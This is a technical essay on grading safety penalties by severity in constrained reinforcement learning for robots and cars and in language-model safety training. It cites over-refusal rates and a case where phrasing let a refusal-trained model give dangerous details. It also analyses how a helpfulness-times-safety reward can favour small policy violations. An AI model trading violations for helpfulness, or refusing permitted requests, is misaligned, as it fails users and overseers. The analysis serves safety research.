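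The experiments provide little evidence about grading costs by depth. He et al. describe the usual costs as indicators, but their appendix gives the original hazard cost as max(0, R − D), where R is the hazard's radius and D is the distance to it. If the code followed this formula, the original cost, with which both algorithms failed, was already graded by depth. A cost outside the hazard did help, but it measures danger instead of severity.

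### Checking what the policy would do nearby

A designer who knows something about the task can get a denser signal without a search. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, start from simple rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". They then calculate how often the policy would break the relevant rule in situations like the present one:

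1. When a rule applies, the algorithm defines a region of similar situations. For the rule above, the obstacle stays very close in front while the goal's position and the other sensor readings can take any value.
2. It draws random situations from this region and feeds them to the policy network.
3. It calculates the share of them in which the network would choose the forbidden action, and subtracts this violation metric from the reward.

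If the robot would drive forward in 30 of 100 sampled situations, the metric is 0.3. Computing this doesn't require the robot to collide 30 times. An exact calculation took about two and a half minutes, too slow to repeat throughout training. Estimating the metric from 100 samples took about 0.05 seconds, with an average error of 0.69%.

Marchesini and colleagues tested the metric on a small wheeled robot that had to find goals without a map. The simulated obstacles were visible to its sensors but not solid, so the robot could take a shortcut through them and incur a cost. The results below are from a room the robot hadn't trained in.

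| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Violation metric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| PPO with a binary collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| PPO with the violation metric as a penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| PPO with a moving multiplier | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The violation metric led to 20% more goals and 30% fewer collisions than the binary penalty. A heavier penalty alone would probably have reduced goals as well as collisions. Since both improved, the metric seems to have helped the robot learn. The binary-penalty runs varied widely, though, with a standard deviation of 8.3 on the collision cost.

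An exact check of the trained policies gave a less impressive result. In the training room with fixed obstacles, Marchesini and colleagues added up the shares for three rules, so the worst possible score was 3. The policies trained with the metric scored 1.11, those with a binary penalty 1.21, and those with no penalty 1.24. The gap was larger with moving obstacles, where the scores were 0.31, 0.44 and 1.0, in the same order. Some of the situations in these regions may never occur in practice, which could explain why the fixed-obstacle scores were high even for the safest policies.

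The method needs rules that fit the task, and the handwritten rules had gaps. On average, fewer than one applied when the robot reached an unsafe situation. Marchesini and colleagues filled these gaps by creating a new rule around each unsafe situation, forbidding the action that had led there. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) extends this idea by merging rules that cover similar situations. The paper reports higher reward and fewer violations than earlier methods.

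For a severity-weighted constraint, the violation metric has the same limitation as a proximity cost. A score of 0.3 means the policy would make a mistake in 30% of similar situations, but it doesn't measure how severe the mistake would be. A hospital robot that would bump into a linen trolley half the time scores worse than one that would run into a patient a third of the time.

### Penalties that grow near the budget

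Some newer methods leave the benchmark's cost unchanged and grade the penalty instead. To reduce overshooting, they make training respond before the total cost reaches the budget.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises ever more steeply as the policy nears its budget. If the policy is s units of cost under budget, the barrier acts like a multiplier of

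λ = 1/(τ · s)

where τ is a constant. With τ = 10, the price of a unit of cost is 0.02 when the policy is 5 units under budget and 1 when it is 0.1 under. Below a gap of 0.01, and everywhere over budget, the price stays at 10, which prevents it from growing without limit. The method also adds a bonus for exploring actions that strongly affect the cost when the policy is close to its budget.

They tested it on four simulated walking robots with speed limits. The table shows average reward first and average cost second.

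| Robot (budget) | New method | Moving multiplier | Older barrier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342 / 239 | 1,307 / 259 | 1,096 / 247 |
| Walker (333) | 3,572 / 313 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,138 / 344 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752 / 449 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,966 / 505 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,747 / 432 | 3,303 / 515 | 3,835 / 476 |

The new method met the budget on all four robots. On three, it had a higher reward and a lower cost than the moving multiplier, so it had learned a better policy for the same problem. But the older method also uses a logarithmic barrier and went over budget three times, so the improvement must come partly from the other changes.

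Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the policy a small incentive to stay under budget, and this incentive fades as the policy gets safer. If x is the excess cost, training subtracts η times

x when x ≥ 0, and α(e^(x/α) − 1) when x < 0

η sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets how quickly the incentive to cut cost fades as a policy gets further under budget. With α = 0.5, a policy 0.5 units under budget has 37% of the full incentive, and a policy 2 units under has about 2%.

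Hazra and colleagues state that this leaves the best policy unchanged if η is at least as large as the multiplier λ at the original optimum. That seems only approximately true, because when η is larger than λ, the incentive to hold back at the budget line is already stronger than the reward for using up the budget, so the best policy stops slightly short of it. With η = 2, α = 0.5 and a constant λ of 1, it stops about 0.35 units short, which hardly matters when the budget is 25. The method is meant to make training more stable, and it had the lowest overall violations on two of three benchmark groups. However, Hazra and colleagues chose a different α for each group, and in their tests on two robots, lowering α to 0.1 raised reward but caused frequent violations.

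In *Safety Modulation*, Zhang and Guo (2025) multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as an episode's total cost approaches the budget. The total, C, includes the costs so far and a network's prediction of future costs. With their settings and a budget of 25, the factor is almost exactly 1 − 3^(C−25).

| Expected total cost C | 20 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor on the reward | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 | −8 |

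Each violation has a cost of 1, but its effect depends on how many others the agent expects. The first violation in an episode barely changes the factor, while the 25th cuts it from 0.67 to 0. In a hospital, the robot could lose almost no reward for knocking over a patient at the start of a round and all of it for scuffing a wall at the end. The formula also assumes positive rewards. When C is 27, which is over budget, a reward of −1 for moving away from the goal becomes +8.

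In six Safety Gym tasks, with three training runs each, Zhang and Guo's method kept the cost close to 25 and earned more reward than PPO with a moving multiplier. Their tests of individual components also suggest that the method helps the policy learn. When they didn't gradually lower the budget from 50 to 25 early in training, reward was much lower on the harder of two tasks. When they stopped the policy from learning directly through the cost prediction, reward rose more slowly on both.

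All three methods respond only to a total, so they don't distinguish between the kinds of harm that produced it. A designer could combine any of them with severity weights. The weights would then determine how many scuffs count as much as one injury, while the barrier or factor would make training more stable.

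## What severity-graded penalties did in language-model training

The control experiments mostly graded a penalty by depth or by distance from danger. In 2025 OpenAI graded it by how badly a chatbot's answer broke the company's safety rules. Its earlier safety training had rewarded a model for refusing unsafe requests and answering safe ones. The new method, safe-completion training, rewards helpful answers and reduces the reward more for worse violations. OpenAI used it for GPT-5, which gave fewer and milder unsafe answers than an earlier model, but the experiments don't establish that severity grading was the reason.

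### Judging the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of the older method with two questions about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both ask for the same electrical details. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse unsafe requests, fully answered the question that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the one that began "Tell me how to light". The details are equally dangerous in both cases, but refusal training had made the response depend on how the request sounded. This is a particular problem for dual-use questions, common in biology and computer security, where the same answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

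Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate good examples, which Yuan and colleagues produce as follows:

1. They attach the written safety policy for the relevant category, such as privacy or illicit activity, to a request. They tell a reasoning model to consult the policy and then answer directly, give only high-level guidance, or refuse and suggest alternatives.
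2. The reasoning model writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that can see the policy filters out unsafe answers.
3. The new model trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer, without the attached policy. It therefore has to learn to recall and apply the policy unprompted.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores the safety of each answer, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

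r = h · s

The value of s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline, low-severity violation. An answer can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives.

This scale is narrower than the severity weights in the hospital example. It separates borderline violations from clear ones, but it doesn't rank the clear ones by the harm they could do. Any definite violation can get a 0, so clear instructions for shoplifting may score the same as clear instructions for a biological weapon.

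### Results for two pairs of models

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training, but one received refusal training and the other safe-completion training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, labelled each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

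In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others, though slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness because it offered warnings and alternatives instead of only refusing. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 for every kind of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

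A model rated the harmfulness of each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. In both pairs, safe-completion training moved unsafe answers towards the milder ratings. In a separate test of 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models in the controlled pair were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

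Yuan and colleagues also had people compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human judgment | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe or borderline safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
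| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The safe-completion model gave answers rated "unsafe", the lowest rating, 33% less often than the refusal-trained model, and GPT-5 Thinking gave them 50% less often than o3.

### What made the failures milder

The controlled comparison replaces the whole safety-training method, so it can't isolate the effect of grading by severity. The safe-completion model was also trained on different examples and rewarded for indirect help, and either change could make its failures milder. A model that has learned to give general guidance will tend to leave out dangerous details even when it should have refused altogether, and Yuan and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism. Training a third model with s rounded to 0 or 1, and everything else unchanged, would show what the intermediate scores contribute, but the paper doesn't report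 one.

OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit activity. The old test was whether a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", and broad overviews are allowed. They don't specify which policy the refusal-trained model in the controlled pair learned, so the change in policy may account for part of the difference.

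The main severity results cover only unsafe answers, so they can make a model look safer when it has only added mild failures. If one model gives 100 unsafe answers, 40 of them seriously harmful, and another gives the same 40 plus 160 mild ones, the share of serious failures falls from 40% to 20%. This may have happened on a small scale with the malicious prompts about illicit activity, where Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly mild.

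It can't explain the biorisk result, though. GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers than o3 on those prompts, so its moderate- and high-harm answers per prompt must have fallen by more than 1 − 14.7/42.7, or about two thirds. An appendix also reports severity as a share of all answers, with a similar shift in both pairs. The 33% and 50% reductions in the human ratings are also based on shares of all answers. So serious failures probably did become rarer.

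The size of the decrease is less certain, because a language model assigned the severity levels, and its published instructions name the four levels without defining them. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), which labels requests and responses on the same severity scale, reports that responses are harder for language models to grade than requests. The human ratings are an independent check, but their scale runs from "unsafe" through two borderline levels to "safe". A reviewer might reasonably rate a clear guide to shoplifting "unsafe", so fewer "unsafe" ratings could mean fewer clear violations rather than less severe ones.

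GPT-5 Thinking's gains over o3 could also come from other differences between the models, since a more capable model may be better at applying a written policy. The controlled pair of models is better evidence for the effect of safe-completion training, and it showed smaller safety gains.

### Multiplying compared with constraining

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes safe-completion training as maximising helpfulness "subject to the safety policy's constraints". However, the formula allows helpfulness to make up for a violation, so a fully helpful answer that slightly breaks the policy can score higher than a compliant answer that is half as helpful.

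| Answer | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward h · s | Reward if any violation scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Full compliance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training favours the violation under the graded score, but favours compliance under a binary score that treats every violation as 0. In general, training favours a violating answer if its safety score exceeds the compliant answer's helpfulness divided by the violating answer's helpfulness, a ratio of 0.5 in this example.

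A CMDP would treat h as the reward and 1 − s as the cost. Suppose the model faces this choice on every prompt, and the cost budget is 0.1. The violating answer has a cost of 0.4, so the model can give it on only a quarter of prompts. At that point λ is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the two answers are worth the same after the penalty. With a budget of zero, the model must always comply. Training on the product instead favours the violating answer on every prompt, for an average cost of 0.4. The product has no cost budget and no multiplier that rises when the budget is exceeded.

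The product also makes the penalty depend on how helpful the answer is. Lowering s from 1 to 0.6 takes 0.4 off the reward for a fully helpful answer, but only 0.04 if h is 0.1. A given percentage drop in safety lowers the reward as much as the same percentage drop in helpfulness. The exponent on s, which is 1 in the published formula, acts partly as a severity weight. If OpenAI raised it to 2, making the formula h · s², safety would count for more, and the violating answer would get only 0.36, less than the compliant answer's 0.5.

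Multiplication has an advantage for the worst answers. If training subtracted a penalty of 0.8 · (1 − s) from helpfulness, a fully helpful answer with s = 0 would still get a reward of 0.2, more than a safe answer with h = 0.1. Under multiplication, its reward is zero. But a safe answer with h = 0 also gets zero, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer a useless refusal to a dangerous answer. The credit for indirect help reduces this problem, because a refusal with an explanation and alternatives can get a positive reward.

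We would expect the slight loss of safety on malicious prompts about illicit activity if the reward let the model trade small violations for helpfulness. The loss is only weak evidence of such a trade, though, because a model that offers alternatives also has more opportunities to break the policy than one that only refuses.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI had previously balanced safety and helpfulness by adding scores together. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short summary of the new method, names rule-based rewards as the approach it developed for GPT-4. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, calculate the total reward as

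R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Here R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness. Each φ is a feature of the answer estimated by a grader model, such as the probability that the answer criticises the user or contains disallowed content. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the request calls for an answer, a firm refusal or, for self-harm, a gentler refusal.

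Mu and colleagues fit the weights w instead of choosing them individually:

1. They write rules that rank the possible kinds of answer. For a request that the model should refuse, a short, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, and both rank above disallowed content.
2. A language model writes four answers of varying quality for each of about 6,700 prompts.
3. A fitting procedure adjusts the weights to minimise max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), averaged over pairs of answers.

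If the better answer scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6. The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher. Fitting with this loss is quick, and the researchers needed to hand-label only 518 answers, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

The fitted weights reflect how faults rank more than how severe they are. The procedure requires a polite refusal to outscore a judgmental one by a margin of 1, the same margin it requires between a judgmental refusal and a bomb recipe. All disallowed content also belongs to a single class, so a minor leak ranks the same as a complete recipe.

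Mu and colleagues compared the method with training on helpfulness data alone and with training on helpfulness data plus human safety ratings. Members of the research team labelled the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
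| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it gives them equal importance. Rule-based rewards had the highest F1 score. Compared with human ratings, they reduced needless refusals by 12.3 percentage points but raised disallowed content by 2.7. The ranking therefore depends on how severely each error is weighted, and the model trained on human ratings is better if a point of disallowed content is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a point of needless refusals.

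Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, equally spaced from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. These generally caused more needless refusals than fitted weights. When they multiplied the hand-set weights by ten, the model was about as safe as the one trained on human ratings and refused far fewer safe requests. Scaling up every weight works much like raising λ in a CMDP.

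*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also fits a weighted sum of scores to rankings, but it uses a longer list of behaviours, and the language model being trained provides both the scores and the rankings. The weights therefore depend on how much each fault affects that model's own rankings.

### Tests and uses in 2026

The cleanest comparison of a graded reward with a binary one comes from Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They used Jev, a commercial judge model that estimates the probability p that an answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, the graded reward was 1 − p, and the binary reward was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, twice with each reward and kept everything else the same.

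Before this training, 28.7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, succeeded. This fell to 4.0% and 15.3% in the two runs with the graded reward, and to 16.3% and 16.7% in the two with the binary reward. The graded reward was therefore much better in one run and only slightly better in the other.

The training algorithm helps explain why grading might matter. For each prompt, it samples eight answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. On harmful prompts, all eight rewards were the same in 92% of groups with the binary reward and in 70% to 75% with the graded one. Like proximity costs for robots, the graded reward gave the model more information to learn from.

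Lee and colleagues also counted answers that Jev had confidently passed as safe but a reference model classified as harmful. In the main graded run, these fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. With the binary reward, they rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. These counts are probably too high, since human labelers in two other graded runs marked only 13.3% of such answers as harmful.

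This reward, like the classifier that Pandit and colleagues used, scores the probability of harm, not its severity. Lee and colleagues say they did not test three or five reward levels, which they list as a limitation.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a five-level reward rubric. An answer scores 1 if it contains no substantive harmful content, 2 if it leaks a minor risky detail, 3 if it helps only partially, 4 if it is mostly actionable and 5 if it fully carries out the harmful request. The model's private reasoning is graded separately. The rubric measures how much harmful help the answer provides, which resembles the depth of a violation in a control task. It doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm, so a requested slur and working malware can both score 5.

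Others have trained the reward model itself to recognise severity. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests whether a reward model can rank responses by how badly they violate a guideline. Its model was the most accurate of those compared, mainly because of additional training examples that differed in severity. But the test pairs were produced by the same procedure as those examples, so the result doesn't show how well the model would rank violations collected in another way.

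Binary safety scores remain in use. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) adds a safety score of 0 or 1 to a helpfulness score and subtracts a penalty for needless refusals. The safety weight has to be much larger than the refusal weight, because when the two were nearly equal, the model oscillated between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a milder form of this conflict. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later training stage reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the fall in compliance.

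OpenAI still uses the term "safe completions" for its newer models, but its main measure is binary: the share of responses and actions that its safety policies don't disallow (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra matched or exceeded its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety evaluations and refused fewer harmless requests. A higher share of permitted responses means fewer violations, but it doesn't show whether the remaining violations are less severe.

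## Setting severity weights by hand

A rubric with five levels of harm ranks answers, but a training algorithm uses the level numbers as amounts. A designer who sets severity weights by hand therefore has to know how many times worse one harm is than another, which is much harder than knowing which is worse.

### Ranking harms and measuring them

Suppose the hospital's incident form has four levels: 1 for a scuffed wall, 2 for a dropped tray, 3 for a bruise and 4 for a broken wrist. This is an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the harms but not the distances between them. The numbers 1, 5, 20 and 50 would give the same order. But if the levels are summed as costs, one broken wrist counts the same as four scuffed walls, so the choice of numbers can change which policy looks safer.

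Over 100 rounds, suppose policy P breaks one wrist and policy Q scuffs six walls.

| Weights for the four levels | Cost of P | Cost of Q | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 6 | P |
| 1, 5, 20, 50 | 50 | 6 | Q |
| 11, 15, 30, 60 | 60 | 66 | P |

The last row adds 10 to every weight in the row above. The order of the weights and the gaps between them stay the same, but Q has six incidents and P has one, so the addition makes Q look worse. To add up harms, the designer needs a ratio scale, like length or mass, on which zero means no harm and twice the number means twice the harm. She can freely change only the unit of such a scale.

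Ordinal scales are common in AI research. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) asks a judge model to rate the harm in a chatbot's response from 1 (negligible) through 2 (petty, reversible wrongdoing) to 5 (catastrophic). These ratings are enough to sort responses, but averaging them would give the same score, 1.8, to a chatbot with one catastrophic response in five and to one with four petty responses in five, if the remaining responses were rated 1. *Game of Thought* (2026) uses severity scores as weights. It asked ChatGPT to score diseases from 1 to 10 by how life-threatening they are and how urgently they need treatment, but the prompt didn't specify that a 10 should be ten times as bad as a 1.

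### Risk matrices

The severity scale in a hospital's risk matrix would be a convenient source of weights, since the hospital probably already has one. A risk matrix is a table that rates hazards by how often they happen and how bad they are, and gives each combination of ratings a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that little research tests whether these tables improve decisions, although organisations use them for everything from terrorism to highway construction. He also objected that a matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

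A matrix can also rank the smaller risk higher. Suppose the hospital calls a harm "serious" if its weight is above 10, and "common" if it happens more than once in 100 rounds. Bruises have a weight of 20 and happen 1.5 times per 100 rounds, so they are serious and common and get top priority. Broken wrists have a weight of 50 and happen once per 100 rounds, so they are serious but not common and rank lower, even though their weighted total is 50 and that of the bruises is 30. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this risk inversion and illustrates it with Cox's example of fuel leaks rated under a US military standard.

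Talbot (2018), a consultant, lists Cox's objections but still defends the matrices as a quick way to set priorities in a workshop, which seems reasonable for deciding what to discuss first. A constrained learner avoids the problem of sorting frequencies into bands, because it counts how often each harm happens. It still has the same problem with severity if its weights are the row numbers of the matrix.

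### Severity scales from other fields

Vehicle safety researchers have measured how injuries depend on the force of a crash. Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves to US crash records from 2010 to 2015. Delta V, written D here, is the total change in a vehicle's speed during the crash, in miles per hour. For all types of crash together, the probability that an occupant has a serious or worse injury is

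p(D) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.954 − 0.1637·D))

This gives about 2.5% at 20 mph and 40% at 40 mph.

The curves predict injuries but don't measure how bad each injury is. A designer could take severity values from the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses and has to compare the costs and benefits of its rules. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) values each injury level as a fraction of a death.

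| Injury level | 1, minor | 2, moderate | 3, serious | 4, severe | 5, critical | 6, fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of a death | 0.003 | 0.047 | 0.105 | 0.266 | 0.593 | 1 |

A severe injury counts about 89 times as much as a minor one when weighted by these fractions, but only four times as much when weighted by level number. Adding up level numbers makes five minor injuries (5) worse than one severe injury (4). Adding up the fractions makes the one severe injury worse (0.266, compared with 0.015 for the five minor ones).

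Together, the two sources let a designer calculate a cost for crash speed instead of guessing it. Multiplying the probability of each injury level by that level's fraction and summing gives an expected harm of about 0.011 deaths per occupant at a speed change of 20 mph and 0.132 at 40 mph. This doubling of the speed change multiplies the harm by 12, whereas a squared cost would multiply it by only 4.

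Wang's data come from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, and they record injuries only for people in vehicles up to ten years old. They describe people inside cars, so they can't be used to predict what happens when a delivery robot hits a patient with a walking frame. The injury levels also group together very different outcomes. Zaloshnja and Miller (2004) note that losing teeth is a level 1 injury but can cause lifelong pain, while a ruptured spleen ranks much higher but often heals fully after surgery.

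Some researchers use the injury curves but choose the severity of each level themselves. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defines harm as the probability of a serious or worse injury, so a certain death and a certain serious injury both score 1. *EPSM* (2025), a safety metric for the perception systems of self-driving cars, assigns scores from 0.2 to 0.8 when a serious injury is likely and from 0.8 to 1 when a death is likely. A certain death therefore scores at most five times as high as a likely serious injury, whereas a death counts about 9.5 times as much as a serious injury under FMCSA's fractions.

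Health researchers compare conditions with disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, derived weights for 231 conditions from a survey of 37,318 people:

1. Each respondent read 15 pairs of short descriptions and picked the healthier person in each pair.
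2. A regression placed the conditions on a line, with larger gaps where respondents agreed more about which was worse.
3. To fix the ends of the scale, respondents chose between preventing 1,000 immediate deaths and preventing a larger number of lifelong cases of some condition.

The first two steps worked fairly well, although respondents changed 21.6% of their answers when they saw the same pair again. The third failed because respondents chose each option about half the time however severe the condition was, so Nomura and colleagues took the ends of the scale from an earlier global study. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, a similar survey in four European countries, also tried an alternative to these trade-off questions. This failure matters for severity weights because the trade-off questions are what turn a ranking into a ratio scale.

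The hospital robot's designer could compare a bruise with a broken wrist by multiplying each injury's disability weight by how long the injury lasts, but disability weights don't cover scuffed walls or late medicine. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit, based on what people would pay to avoid each outcome. The US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, which measures how much people would pay for small reductions in the risk of death, was $11.6 million in 2020. At 0.003 of that value, a minor injury costs $34,800. If repainting a scuff costs $50, a minor injury is as bad as about 700 scuffs, so the weight of 50 used for the robot so far is much too low.

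Occasionally a field has a severity scale designed for the quantity an agent controls. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) rewards an insulin controller using an established clinical measure, the Kovatchev risk index. The index rescales blood sugar logarithmically, because dangerously low readings span a much narrower range (20 to 70 mg/dL) than dangerously high ones (180 to 600), and then squares the result. Designers who borrow a clinical scale still have choices to make. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its thresholds from clinical guidelines and then multiplies the whole risk cost by 0.35. In a constrained problem, this wouldn't change the relative weights of harms, but it would nearly triple the risk that a given budget allows. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia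 Control* (2023) notes that the field has no standard reward. It compares several candidates, which trade off low against high blood sugar differently, by how well each tracks the clinical results that doctors care about.

### Kilometres per crash

A designer can check severity weights from any source by working out what risks they would make acceptable. Knox and colleagues' indifference-point test does this for driving rewards by comparing three trips: the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. The total rewards for these trips are G_success, G_crash and G_parked.

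Almost everyone would rank the crash below staying parked, and staying parked below arriving safely. If the reward function agrees, some mix of successes and crashes is exactly as good as never driving. Let p be the share of successful trips in that mix:

G_parked = p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_crash

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash:

p / (1 − p) = (G_parked − G_crash) / (G_success − G_parked)

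The top of the fraction is what a crash loses compared with staying parked, and the bottom is what a success gains. A successful trip covers the whole route and a crash covers half of it, so the car drives

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

for every crash.

In Knox and colleagues' worked example, the route is 1 km, a crash scores −10, staying parked scores −5 and a success scores 10. The fraction is 5/15, or one success for every three crashes, and p is 0.25. At that rate, the car drives 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per crash. Under this reward function, driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car averages more than 830 metres between crashes.

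Knox and colleagues examined ten driving papers in detail and could do the calculation for nine. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked a guaranteed crash halfway along the route above staying parked, so they failed without any need to consider a mix of outcomes. One was for a racing video game, where this ranking matters less. In the reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car earns 1 point per metre and loses 0.00002 points if the collision damage is total. On a 1 km route, crashing halfway scores 501 and staying parked scores 0.

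The other two ranked the three trips correctly but accepted far too much risk.

| | LeTS-Drive, driving in a crowd | Isele and colleagues, crossing an intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Staying parked | −120 | −1 |
| Success | −31.42 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −2,342 | −10.1 |
| Successes per crash at the indifference point | 25 | 5 |
| Route length | 0.04 km | 0.02 km |
| Distance per crash | 1.02 km | 0.11 km |

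(Knox and colleagues' appendix prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, but their formula gives −2,342, which also matches their final answer.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far people drive per police-reported crash. Their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old is roughly 2,000 km. They assume that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober driver of the same age would drive about 75,000 km per crash, and drivers in their fifties go further still. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, the stricter of the two rewards, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would be acceptable. For the intersection reward to require even 2,000 km per crash, its designers would have had to raise the crash penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

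The exact distances are uncertain because the calculations use assumed speeds and route lengths, and because some crashes are never reported to the police. Such errors are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

Designers might defend a low penalty by arguing that a car penalized too heavily for crashes early in training will learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The moving multiplier in a CMDP works similarly, but it stops rising when the car meets its budget, regardless of the penalty it has reached.

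The same test works on newer rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated drivers 1 point for reaching their goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision, after which they can keep driving. A completed trip with one collision scores 0.25, more than the 0 for staying parked, and a driver breaks even at four collisions in three completed trips. These weights may be harmless in a simulator, but they are unsuitable for a real car.

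### Asking the people responsible

The designer can apply the test to severity weights by turning each ratio into a choice between harms and putting it to the people who will have to answer for the result. If an injury has a weight of 50 and a scuff a weight of 1, she can ask the head nurse whether one patient knocked over is as bad as 50 scuffed walls. She should also ask whether the nurse would accept a 1 in 50 chance of knocking over a patient to avoid one certain scuff. The two questions are mathematically the same, because 50 × 1/50 = 1, but the second sounds much worse. If the nurse would accept a chance of at most 1 in 10,000, the weight should be at least 10,000.

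Asking about several pairs shows whether the answers are consistent. If staff consider a dropped tray as bad as 5 scuffs, and an injury as bad as 20 dropped trays, they should consider an injury as bad as 100 scuffs. If they answer 1,000 when asked directly, at least one of the three answers is wrong, and it is better to find that out before training.

These questions settle the trade-off between harms, but the trade-off between harm and deliveries depends on λ. Once training has produced a value for λ, the designer can repeat the original test, replacing the parked car with the option of leaving the robot in its dock. With a budget of 0.1, where an injury subtracted 1,000 units of reward, a delivery worth 12 units would beat staying in the dock if the chance of an injury was below 1.2%. With a budget of 0.5, where an injury subtracted 43 units, the same delivery would be worth making at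 any risk below 28%. The budget would still stop the robot from taking such a risk on every round, but a hospital that saw the 28% figure would probably want a different budget or a separate limit on injuries.

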